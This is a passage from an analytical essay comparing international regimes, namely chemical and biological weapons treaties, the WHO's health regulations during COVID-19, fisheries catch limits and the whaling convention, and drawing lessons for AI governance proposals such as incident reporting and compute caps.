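Eight states declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of it had been destroyed. Not all of this was due to the treaty. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to make deep cuts. India is better evidence of the treaty's effect, because it had denied having chemical weapons and then declared a stockpile when it joined.

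The OPCW has done less well with weapons that governments hid. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. It kept some back, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that was identifying those responsible. OPCW members then voted, over Russian opposition, to let the organization name perpetrators itself, and it has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. The biological convention's members could not have overruled Russia in this way, because they decide by consensus. But the OPCW's findings did not lead to a sufficient penalty, and inspectors gained much better access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

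Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies responsibility.

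### Inspectors or technology?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. Inspectors may not fully explain the difference, because the weapons also differ in ways that affect how well inspection works. Tucker points out that an army needs chemical agents by the ton, while a small amount of a biological agent can be militarily significant. Many chemical warfare agents have no legitimate use, so finding them is enough to show a violation. A biological plant can remove the evidence within hours, before even a short-notice inspection begins.

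The chemical treaty's history helps separate the two explanations, because its inspectorate, the OPCW, faced both large stockpiles and small secret ones. It did very well with the large stockpiles but poorly with the small ones, in both Syria and Russia. The small stockpiles are closer to the biological problem, which suggests that a biological inspectorate with the same powers would not have matched the OPCW's success.

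Inspections would still have had some value, even though the technology meant that no inspection system could promise to find every violation. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people at many sites. When American and British experts visited some of the institutes in 1991, they left convinced that the work was offensive, even though their hosts had prepared for them. Inspectors in Iraq also eventually uncovered the biological weapons program there. The lack of inspectors helps explain how a violation as large as the Soviet one lasted so long.

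Inspections would not have ensured that violators were punished. Even if inspectors had proved what happened at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action by the Security Council.

### The negotiations in 2026

In 2022, a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The chairman's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, October 2025) proposed one new body to follow developments in science and another to organize cooperation and aid. It would have raised the support staff from four to seven, and it recommended that another working group consider verification and report to the review conference after next.

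That conference is due in 2032 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026), so even if everything goes well, the convention is unlikely to have inspectors before its sixtieth anniversary.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. They had settled the section on voluntary declarations, most of the list of verification topics and how the science body would report. The figure overstates how close the negotiation was to success, because all of the agreed text is provisional until members accept the whole report, and much of what they agreed on verification is an agenda for later talks.

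The remaining disputes resemble those of the 1990s. Countries that import biological equipment still want a way to challenge export refusals, and exporting countries want to keep the decision for themselves. The United States had doubts about legally binding verification and about letting outside donors, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation. Russia and Iran have raised the most persistent objections in recent sessions. A United Nations transcript of the last meeting shows that delegates were divided over whether a new advisory group "may", "should" or "will" write a report. They also had not decided whether the new bodies would need consensus for everything they do.

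Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was hopeful but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The working group's final session opened on December 7, 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the group to reach consensus that week. The group's report would go to the 2027 review conference, for which members had not yet set dates.

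Deciding by vote instead of consensus has limits too. When India blocked consensus on the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. India has not joined, which has helped keep the treaty from taking effect.

Enforcement of the convention failed, and better drafting in 1972 would probably not have prevented this, because the Soviet Union was unwilling to admit foreign inspectors. In the AI debate, the case is a warning about banning a technology with mostly civilian uses when nobody can check what it is being used for. Wasil uses the OPCW's trouble with Syria to show that inspectors also depend on someone willing to act on their findings.

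## The World Health Organization and rules governments ignored

By 2019 disease outbreaks were much harder to hide than the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak had been. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, learned of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan a day after local officials alerted hospitals there. It warned every government five days later, but most took little action until March 2020.

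### A bargain about reporting

The International Health Regulations, which set the rules for disease outbreaks, had 196 parties when COVID-19 appeared. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* (Broberg, 2020) traces them to a conference on cholera in 1851. The 1969 version ended up covering only cholera, plague and yellow fever. It also relied on governments to report their own outbreaks, which they often failed to do. The 2005 version covers any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern".

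The Regulations depend on a bargain, described in *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026). A government that finds a dangerous outbreak reports it early, and in return other governments restrict travel and trade no more than they need to. The duty to report has exact deadlines, giving a government 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO if it might be an international emergency. The duty of restraint is looser, because a government may go beyond the WHO's advice if its measures protect people at least as well as that advice would and no milder measure would do.

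The WHO can take several steps without the affected state's consent. It can act on reports from journalists, researchers or other governments, and ask the state to verify them. Its director-general can declare an emergency after consulting the state and, as a rule, a committee of outside experts, and can then issue temporary recommendations on matters such as airport screening and travel. But the recommendations are only advice, and WHO staff need permission to enter a country, see patients or collect samples. The WHO cannot punish a government that ignores it, and relies on peer pressure and publicity, according to Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*.

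Verification is weak too. Governments grade their own readiness for an epidemic, and before COVID-19 they gave themselves an average of 64 out of 100. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19*, a 2021 review that WHO members requested, found that neither these grades nor outside evaluations predicted how well countries would cope. The United States, for example, had the highest overall score on one independent index.

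Compulsory dues covered only 16 percent of the WHO's approved budget for 2020 and 2021, according to WHO (2025). Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, which donors often reserve for particular projects. The Panel considered this a major risk to the organization's independence.

### From Wuhan to a pandemic

The Panel reconstructed the early weeks from published studies, interviews and internal WHO documents.

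| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 30, 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia |
| December 31 | The WHO hears of the cases through Taiwan's disease agency, an online alert service and its own office in China |
| January 3, 2020 | The WHO formally asks China to verify the reports, and Chinese officials describe 44 cases |
| January 5 | The WHO alerts all governments |
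| January 11 | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public, nine days after a Wuhan laboratory had worked out nearly all of it |
| January 13 | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| January 20 | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |
| January 22–23 | The WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and Wuhan goes into lockdown |
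| January 30 | The director-general declares an emergency, with 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China |
| March 11 | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 known cases in 114 countries |

The Panel concluded that the outbreak probably qualified as an emergency when the committee first met on January 22. It also thought that the WHO could have told governments sooner to assume that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO had warned that this was possible, but it generally based its advice on the balance of existing evidence.

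The eight-day delay probably mattered less than what happened after the declaration. Another 41 days passed before the WHO used the word "pandemic". The Regulations did not define the term, but many governments did not act until around then. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments waited because they did not appreciate the threat and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. If the director-general had declared the emergency on January 22, most governments would probably still have waited.

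The Panel compared 28 countries, chosen to span the range of death rates from lowest to highest. Countries that tried to contain the virus aggressively from the start, such as New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam, did much better than those that waited. This may be partly because earlier epidemics had led several Asian governments to prepare. All 28 countries had received the same warnings from the WHO, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference.

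### Who followed the travel advice

During the West African Ebola epidemic, the WHO advised against general travel bans. In March and April 2015, Rhymer and Speare searched government, travel and news websites and found usable information on the travel policies of 187 states. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries. Another 15 imposed substantial restrictions such as quarantine or a medical certificate. The certificates gave little protection, because an infected person can feel well for up to three weeks and a test may miss the virus until the third day of symptoms.

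Many more governments acted in 2020. *The adoption of international travel measures* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 60 percent of WHO members had adopted some travel measure before the WHO declared an emergency on January 30. That share is not a violation rate, because it includes health screening and travel warnings as well as bans, and because the WHO had not yet issued its emergency recommendations. Stricter measures followed, and about half of all members closed their borders completely at some point that year.

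Travel bans can weaken a country's incentive to report outbreaks. Suppose a health ministry finds a cluster of cases and sees a one in ten chance of an epidemic. If the epidemic happens, the ministry's silence would cost the country an extra $20 billion, so the expected cost of silence is $2 billion. If reporting would cost $1 billion in lost tourism and trade, the ministry should report. If foreign bans would raise that to $3 billion, silence looks cheaper for the country, although it is much worse for everyone else.

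Governments have suffered for reporting outbreaks promptly. Mexico did so when a new influenza appeared in 2009, and 20 countries then banned its pork. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and dozens of governments stopped flights from southern Africa within days. Neither country could do much to retaliate. A country with an outbreak can seldom punish all the states that restrict its travellers, so the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is mostly missing.

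In the Ebola data, only 18 percent of high-income countries barred travellers, compared with 32 percent of lower-middle-income countries, and in Europe just one country did. These figures do not fit well with Bates and colleagues' claim that poorer states often suffer restrictions imposed by richer ones.

It is uncertain how often fear of bans delays a report. Mexico and South Africa both reported despite the risk, and a government gains little by staying silent if journalists are likely to expose the outbreak within days. Broberg thinks the incentive to delay is serious enough to justify paying the poorest states to comply, and that punishing them for late reports would only encourage them to hide more.

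The WHO may also have been wrong to advise against travel limits. Bates and colleagues summarize an earlier review by Grépin and others, which found that bans and border screening delayed epidemics by one to three weeks. If infections double every five days, a three-week delay means about one-eighteenth as many infections on a given date. That can help a government that uses the time to prepare. Grépin and colleagues report that later evidence supports some measures, especially quarantine combined with testing, when governments apply them early and to nearly all travellers.

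Many of the actual restrictions were too narrow to do this. The United States barred most travellers from China in early February 2020, but the virus that took hold in New York came mainly from Europe. Still, a government that ignored the WHO's advice may sometimes have protected its people better than one that followed it. A low compliance rate is therefore poor evidence of how much the breaches harmed public health.

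### Four charges and the SARS comparison

Critics of the WHO's work on COVID-19 say that it had too little power, deferred to China, gave mistaken technical advice and lost the public's trust.

The Panel largely agreed that the WHO needed more power, and recommended that it be able to publish information and send experts to an outbreak without waiting for permission. But the WHO had even less formal power in 2003, when it faced SARS, a disease caused by a related virus. SARS had been spreading in southern China since November 2002, and the Chinese government said little about it until February. In March the WHO issued a global alert, and in April it advised people to postpone trips to Hong Kong and the neighboring province of Guangdong, and later to Beijing and Toronto. No rule clearly authorized such advice. The director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticized China for withholding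 information, and the government dismissed its health minister in April. The epidemic ended in July after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

SARS was also much easier to stop. Patients did not pass on the virus until several days after they fell ill, so doctors could find and isolate them in time. People without symptoms also spread COVID-19, so Brundtland's methods would probably not have contained it. A blunter WHO might still have led more governments to act in February. After SARS, members gave it wider legal authority to collect information but also set conditions the director-general must meet before acting on an emergency. The Panel judged that these 2005 rules "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

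Some evidence supports the charge that the WHO deferred to China. In mid-January 2020 it repeated a Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of spread between people. At the end of the month, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, praised China's openness, although the WHO's first mission to Wuhan had taken three weeks to arrange. The WHO says that it immediately asked China for more information and shared what it had with the world (WHO, 2026). Its officials also had a practical reason to be polite, since they could not enter the country without permission. In internal recordings obtained by the Associated Press, they complained about how little China was telling them.

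This looks more like dependence on a host government than capture. China did not control the emergency committee, and Chinese money is an unlikely explanation because the United States gave the WHO far more. The SARS episode suggests that public criticism can sometimes get more cooperation from Beijing than praise, but one case cannot show that criticism would have worked again.

The technical mistakes are harder to excuse. In March 2020 the WHO told the public flatly that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it took more than a year to say clearly that the virus could spread through the air over longer distances. It did not advise the general public to wear masks until June 2020. In its defense, the early evidence was uncertain and health workers were desperately short of masks. Tedros had warned in February of supply delays of four to six months. But the shortage was a reason to ration masks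 and had no bearing on how the virus spread. Soumya Swaminathan, the organization's chief scientist, said on leaving in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

The United States said it left because it had lost trust in the WHO. The American health department's statement, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026), cites the handling of COVID-19, a failure to reform and political influence from member states. The WHO replies that it never recommended lockdowns or mandates for masks and vaccines, and that governments made those decisions. This is a fair answer to the claim that it overrode national sovereignty, but not to complaints about the quality of its advice. Most other governments seem to have kept their confidence in the organization, as they have approved two 20 percent increases in dues since the pandemic.

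### New rules and a smaller budget

At least 11 high-level panels recommended improvements between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, but governments never carried out most of the proposals. They have done more since. In 2024 members amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, called a "pandemic emergency", and new financing arrangements. The amendments also require the director-general to consider the need to keep health workers and medical supplies moving when recommending travel measures, but they create no penalties for governments that ignore the director-general's recommendations. They took effect in September 2025, although the United States had rejected them.

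An early test came in May 2026, when WHO declared an emergency, at the lower of the two levels, over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Three days later the emergency committee said there was no reason for travel restrictions, DPA's *WHO* (2026) reported. The United States and other countries imposed travel bans anyway, according to IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans*.

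Members also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, on May 20, 2025. It expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. States cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO about 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

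The annex offers states a reward for sharing, much as Broberg proposed, instead of relying only on other governments' restraint. In an emergency, the promise of that reward may be just as hard to keep as a promise of restraint. By April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies. A year later, several rich countries had secured enough vaccine for twice their populations, while fewer than 1 percent of people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

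Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and what laboratories and genetic databases would have to do. After two more weeks of talks in November, a co-chair spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The annex is now due to go to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

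The United States considers itself to have left the WHO on January 22, 2026, but the legal position is less clear. Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* explains that the WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but that when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. It gave notice but left about $260 million unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, says in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* that the WHO has therefore not accepted the withdrawal.

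The US withdrawal has clearly hurt the WHO's finances. The United States had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and giving roughly $570 million more voluntarily, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet*. Members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 staff had left by March 2026, and that in May the fund that pays for the first days of an emergency response held less than $20 million of its $100 million target. China now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Tedros told the WHO's executive board in February that the increases in dues had averted a much worse crisis (UN News, 2026).

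Countries were supposed to report outbreaks promptly, and others were supposed to refrain from needless restrictions in return. This bargain broke down because of enforcement failure, since governments that imposed such restrictions faced almost no penalty. The delay in February had more to do with problem structure. Each government saw little risk in waiting, and the Pandemic Agreement shows that states still refuse to let the WHO order them to act. The legitimacy failure came later and mainly in one country, but that country was the WHO's largest donor.

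The case is most relevant to proposals that states report dangerous AI incidents to an international body. If a government expected a report to lead to restrictions on its own companies, it would have a similar reason not to make one.

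## Fisheries commissions and catch limits above scientific advice

States manage fish that cross borders or live on the high seas through regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs). Many RFMOs can bind governments, whereas the WHO can only advise them on travel. *Follow the Leader* counts 16 that can adopt binding rules. Their main tool is the total allowable catch, a limit on how much all members together may take from one stock (a distinct population of fish) in a year.

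Members of fisheries commissions receive scientific advice before they set a catch limit, and they have often set the limit higher than the scientists advised. The advice, the limit and the catch are all measured in tons, so it is unusually easy to see at which stage a fisheries regime goes wrong.

### How a commission sets a limit

1. Scientists estimate the size of the stock from catch records, surveys and the ages of sampled fish. Unreported catches distort the estimate. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, gives little weight to mackerel catch records from before 2000 for this reason, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025).
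2. A scientific committee turns the estimate into advice, often the catch that would produce the largest yield over the long run. If it offers a range, members can pick the top.
3. Government delegates negotiate the limit. They may go above the advice to protect jobs, or to keep a reluctant member from exempting itself through an objection procedure.
4. Members divide the limit into national quotas. If they cannot agree on shares, they can raise the total until everyone is satisfied, or each can set its own quota.
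5. Fleets fish and governments report the catch. Boats can exceed their quotas, and governments can fail to notice or to say so.

When ministers set catch limits above scientific advice and fleets exceed those limits, the excesses multiply. If scientists advise a catch of 100 tons, ministers set the limit 20 percent higher, and fleets exceed that limit by 30 percent, the catch is 156 tons.

### Bluefin tuna from 2006 to 2010

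Japanese buyers prize the Atlantic bluefin, a large tuna, for sushi. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Says ‘Crystal Ball' Science Cannot Save Bluefin Tuna* (2010) reported that a single fish sometimes sold for more than $100,000. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages two stocks of the fish. The larger stock, which spawns in the Mediterranean, nearly became the standard example of a failed fishery.

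In 2006 the catch limit for this stock was 32,000 tons, but ICCAT's scientists later estimated the actual catch at about 50,000 tons. In autumn 2006 they advised a catch of roughly 15,000 tons or less. Members instead adopted a 15-year recovery plan with limits starting at 29,500 tons, as the Mediterranean fisheries body GFCM (2006) recorded.

| Year | Advised catch (tons) | Adopted limit | Estimated catch |
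|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 15,000 or less | 29,500 | about 61,000 |
| 2008 | 15,000 or less | 28,500 | about 24,000 |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 | about 20,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 | about 11,000 |

In 2007 fleets caught about 46,000 tons more bluefin tuna than the scientists had advised. About a third of the excess was within the catch limit, which was set above the advice, and the rest was caught beyond the limit. WWF's *Race for the last bluefin* estimated that the Mediterranean's purse seiners, boats that surround a school with a net, could by themselves catch double the limit for all types of gear. Many boats towed their tuna alive to cages for fattening. According to *Capture-based aquaculture*, farmers had only a rough estimate of how much went into the cages, so nobody had a reliable weight for the catch. In 2008 a review panel that ICCAT had appointed wrote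 that ICCAT's management of the fishery was "widely regarded as an international disgrace".

The catch then fell quickly, but the limit had little to do with the first drop. In 2008 the limit fell by only 1,000 tons, while the estimated catch fell by more than half. That year ICCAT began requiring every batch of bluefin to carry a catch document from the boat to the final market. ICCAT scientists used these documents to correct reports for 2008 and 2009 that were missing or too low. Even so, some of the drop may be an artifact, because the estimate for 2007 relied largely on how much the fleet could catch. In 2013, Gagern and colleagues reconstructed catches from trade records and found that fleets were still exceeding the limits through 2011.

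The deepest cut in the limit came under the threat of a trade ban. In 2009 Monaco proposed that CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, ban international trade in Atlantic bluefin, which would have closed the Japanese market, where most of the catch went. In November 2009, four months before CITES members were due to vote, ICCAT cut the limit from 22,000 to 13,500 tons, European Sources Online reports. CITES members rejected the ban by 68 votes to 20. In November 2010 ICCAT cut the limit by only 600 tons, while WWF had wanted a cut of more than 6,000, according to a WWF statement reposted by Pick-upau (2010). The timing suggests that the threat mattered a good deal, but the limit was already within the advised range by then, so the case for another large cut was weaker. Some European shops and restaurants also stopped selling bluefin, but it is hard to tell how much difference this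 made.

ICCAT held the limit near 13,000 tons until 2014, and the stock grew faster than most scientists had expected. By 2020 the limit was 36,000 tons, more than in 2006, and in 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern". The recovery was partly luck, because several large generations hatched in the 2000s. But many of those fish would not have lived to spawn if fleets had kept catching 60,000 tons a year.

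### Mackerel and the quarrel over shares

Bluefin fleets broke limits that their governments had agreed to. Mackerel fleets in the northeast Atlantic have mostly kept to their national quotas, but for years those quotas have added up to far more than scientists advised.

*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists six coastal parties that claim the mackerel stock: Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union. Russia also fishes it, mainly in international waters. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) regulates those waters, but only 14 percent of the 2024 catch came from there. The coastal parties have to agree among themselves on the rest.

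In the 2000s mackerel moved north in search of colder water, into seas where Icelandic fishermen had rarely seen them, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau* (2026). Iceland's catch rose from 363 tons in 2005 to 112,000 in 2008, and the Faroese catch from 14,000 tons in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. The newcomers wanted shares that reflected where the fish now were, while the older fishing nations pointed to their historical catches. In 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on shares without Iceland, but that deal lapsed after 2020, by which time Britain had left the EU. Norway then raised the share it claimed from about 22 to 35 percent.

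The table uses ICES data to compare the advice with the sum of the quotas that states declared and with what they caught. For 2010 and 2014, when ICES advised a range, the table shows the top figure.

| Year | Advised catch (tons) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572,000 | 885,000 | 877,000 | 53% |
| 2014 | 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,402,000 | 39% |
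| 2018 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 1,024,000 | 86% |
| 2022 | 795,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,047,000 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 898,000 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577,000 | 761,000 | 755,000 (forecast) | 31% |

A government that limits its catch leaves more fish for the others, which is the usual free-rider problem. States that fish mackerel also have another incentive to overfish, because a large catch now supports a claim to a large share later. Europêche, which represents the EU fishing industry and so has a stake in the matter, complains that the most recent deal rewards countries that had inflated their quotas in this way.

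Lecourrier.vn reports that the spawning stock shrank from nearly 13 million tons in 2014 to about 3 million in 2025. Overfishing was only part of the cause, since ICES also finds that the stock has recently produced few young fish.

In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tons for 2026, 70 percent below its previous advice. Three months later Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tons, according to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). The European Commission warned of "irreversible damage", MarineNews reported in *European Commission warns of ‘irreversible damage’* (2025). That was a strong warning for a catch of this size. ICES had included the same catch in its published scenarios and estimated a 57 percent chance that it would leave the stock below its danger level in 2027, compared with 50 percent under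 the official advice and 39 percent with no fishing.

The shares are a bigger problem than the total. The four parties gave themselves 79.45 percent of the limit, and Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tons, or 22.5 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Together these shares come to about 102 percent, which leaves nothing for the EU or Greenland. The EU at first kept to the scientific advice but adopted the four parties' level in March 2026, as FiskerForum's *EU lifts mackerel quotas* (2026) reports. The expected catch for 2026 is roughly 397,000 tons, a third above the four-party limit and more than twice what scientists advised. That is still only about half of the 2025 catch, so the states did cut back a great deal once the stock was in trouble.

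They have also started to pressure Russia. Since August 28, 2026, NEAFC has capped Russian mackerel catches in international waters at 1,495 tons and barred other members from refuelling boats that carry more. The EU, Britain and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and keep such boats out of their ports, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Similar pressure worked for bluefin, but Russian boats can land their fish at home.

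ICES advises a mackerel catch of 352,938 tons for 2027, double its advice for 2026. The advice rose mainly because scientists found about twice as many young fish as they had expected, and ICES had warned that its forecast depended heavily on assumptions about those fish. They hatched before anyone set the 2026 limit, so the increase does not vindicate the higher limit, although the head of a Scottish industry group said it did (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). The four parties' shares apply through 2028, but the six coastal states still have no agreement that includes all of them.

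Norway and Russia manage a similar problem better in the Barents Sea. Since the 1970s they have set aside a portion of its cod for other countries and split the rest evenly. For 2025 they set a limit of 340,000 tons, 9 percent above the roughly 312,000 that scientists had advised. In October 2026 they agreed on quotas for 2027 despite conflicts over ports and fishing grounds, according to *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* (Nilsen, 2026). Two states can agree on shares more easily than seven can, and Norway and Russia did so before the stock had moved.

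A comparison within ICCAT also suggests that agreed catch shares matter. The commission eventually controlled bluefin fishing, but *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that it has never agreed on how to divide up Atlantic yellowfin tuna, and that fleets have exceeded the yellowfin limit for 12 years running.

### How typical these cases are

*Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) scored 18 regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs) on their rules, using 26 criteria of good practice, and on the condition of the stocks they managed. The average score was 57 percent for rules and 49 percent for stocks, and two-thirds of the stocks were depleted or overfished. A newer evaluation scored 16 organizations on 100 questions, and they averaged 45.5 out of 100, according to Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas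 fisheries managers* (2025). These results do not show a decline, because the two evaluations asked different questions. A depleted stock is also a poor measure of an organization's effectiveness, since fleets may have depleted it before the organization existed, and it might be in worse shape without one.

The best evidence on how catch limits compare with scientific advice comes from Europe. Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, found that EU ministers set about seven in ten catch limits above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015, by 20 percent on average, though the excess shrank over time. Froese and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic failure of European fisheries management*, argue that the advice itself was often too high. In the western Baltic, official forecasts repeatedly predicted recoveries that never came, so even limits that followed the advice would have allowed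 too much fishing. Froese and colleagues want an independent body to set the limits, much as a central bank sets interest rates. Ministers do sometimes go below the advice, as they did in setting the 2027 limit for central Baltic herring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026).

The case for optimism is strongest for tuna, which RFMOs manage almost everywhere. Juan-Jordá and colleagues (2022) tracked the extinction risk of tunas, billfishes and oceanic sharks since 1950. The risk to tunas and billfishes rose for about 58 years, then began to fall as fishing pressure eased. The risk to sharks, which the same organizations hardly regulated, kept rising. This comparison is much better evidence than a count of depleted stocks, because the same boats often catch both groups in the same waters.

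Hilborn and colleagues (2020) found that scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's catch, were growing on average and did best where management was most intensive. Governments tend to assess the stocks they also manage well, so the stocks that supply the other half are probably in worse condition. Many of the successes are also in national waters, where a single government can enforce its own rules.

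### Agreeing on the rule before the bad news

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns each new stock estimate into a catch limit. The rule that the four mackerel parties asked ICES to test has a common form. While the spawning stock is above a trigger level, fleets fish at a fixed target rate. Below that level,

fishing rate = target rate × (spawning stock ÷ trigger level)

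With the 2025 ICES figures, the formula gives 0.191 × (2.74 million ÷ 4.12 million), or about 0.127, which corresponds to a catch of 299,010 tons. The four parties' limit for 2026 matched this figure, although they had no agreed rule at the time. ICES advised a lower catch because the stock had fallen below its danger level, where ICES applies a stricter standard.

Without a formula for setting catch limits, ministers negotiate each cut when they already know which ports will lose money. If they choose the formula years ahead, nobody knows whether the next change will be a cut or an increase, so they can more easily agree on a reasonable one. This advantage disappears once the stock has collapsed. By 2026, choosing a formula for mackerel largely meant choosing the next year's catch. That year, five coastal states asked ICES to test rules that would still allow some fishing if mackerel fell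 below safe limits, according to ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*.

ICCAT adopted a rule for setting bluefin catch limits in 2022, after scientists had tested several candidates in simulations. The first limit under the rule, 40,570 tons a year for 2023 to 2025, was an increase, so nobody yet knows whether members would accept a deep cut.

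Other fisheries show how a harvest control rule can fail. The EU, Norway and Britain have one for North Sea herring. It allowed a catch of 287,772 tons for 2026, but they set the limit at 328,556, or 14 percent more, according to SeafoodSource's *ICES boosts North Sea herring catch advice*. For another herring stock, which spawns off Norway, six parties including Russia have agreed on the formula for the total catch but not on how to divide it. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, says in *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* that fleets still overexploit the stock. A harvest control rule sets only the total catch, and it works only if governments have also agreed on each party's share.

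Bluefin management broke down mainly because the rules were poorly enforced, and it recovered after catch documents made the fish traceable and a proposed trade ban threatened to close the main market. This is evidence against the skeptics' premise that no design can overcome such problems, although the remedy depended on one country buying most of the catch. The mackerel dispute comes from the structure of the problem, because the fish moved and no way of dividing them has satisfied everyone.

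Fisheries come up in the AI debate much less often than nuclear weapons. They are most relevant to proposals to limit computing power. A ceiling on each training run would apply equally to everyone, but a cap on total computing power would force governments to negotiate national shares.

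## The International Whaling Commission and its legal exits

The 1946 whaling convention has an objection procedure, as several fisheries commissions do. It also lets governments license the killing of whales for science and lets members leave with about six months' notice. Japan used all three exits between 1982 and 2019.

### What the convention allows

Fifteen countries signed the convention in Washington. Almost all of its limits on whaling are in an attached Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) can amend with three-quarters of the votes cast.

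Under Article V, an amendment takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies members of it. If a government objects within that time, the amendment is delayed for all members by another 90 days, during which other governments can also object. It then binds every member that has not objected. The extra delay protects governments from having to accept a lower catch limit that a rival has just refused, but it also makes one objection more likely to lead to others.

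Article VIII lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. This whaling is exempt from every other rule in the convention, and the whalers may sell the meat. The commission's Scientific Committee comments on a planned permit but can't block it.

To withdraw, a member gives notice by January 1 and leaves on June 30. The commission's rules then no longer bind it, but it loses its vote and its right to issue scientific permits.

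### Blue whale units and false reports

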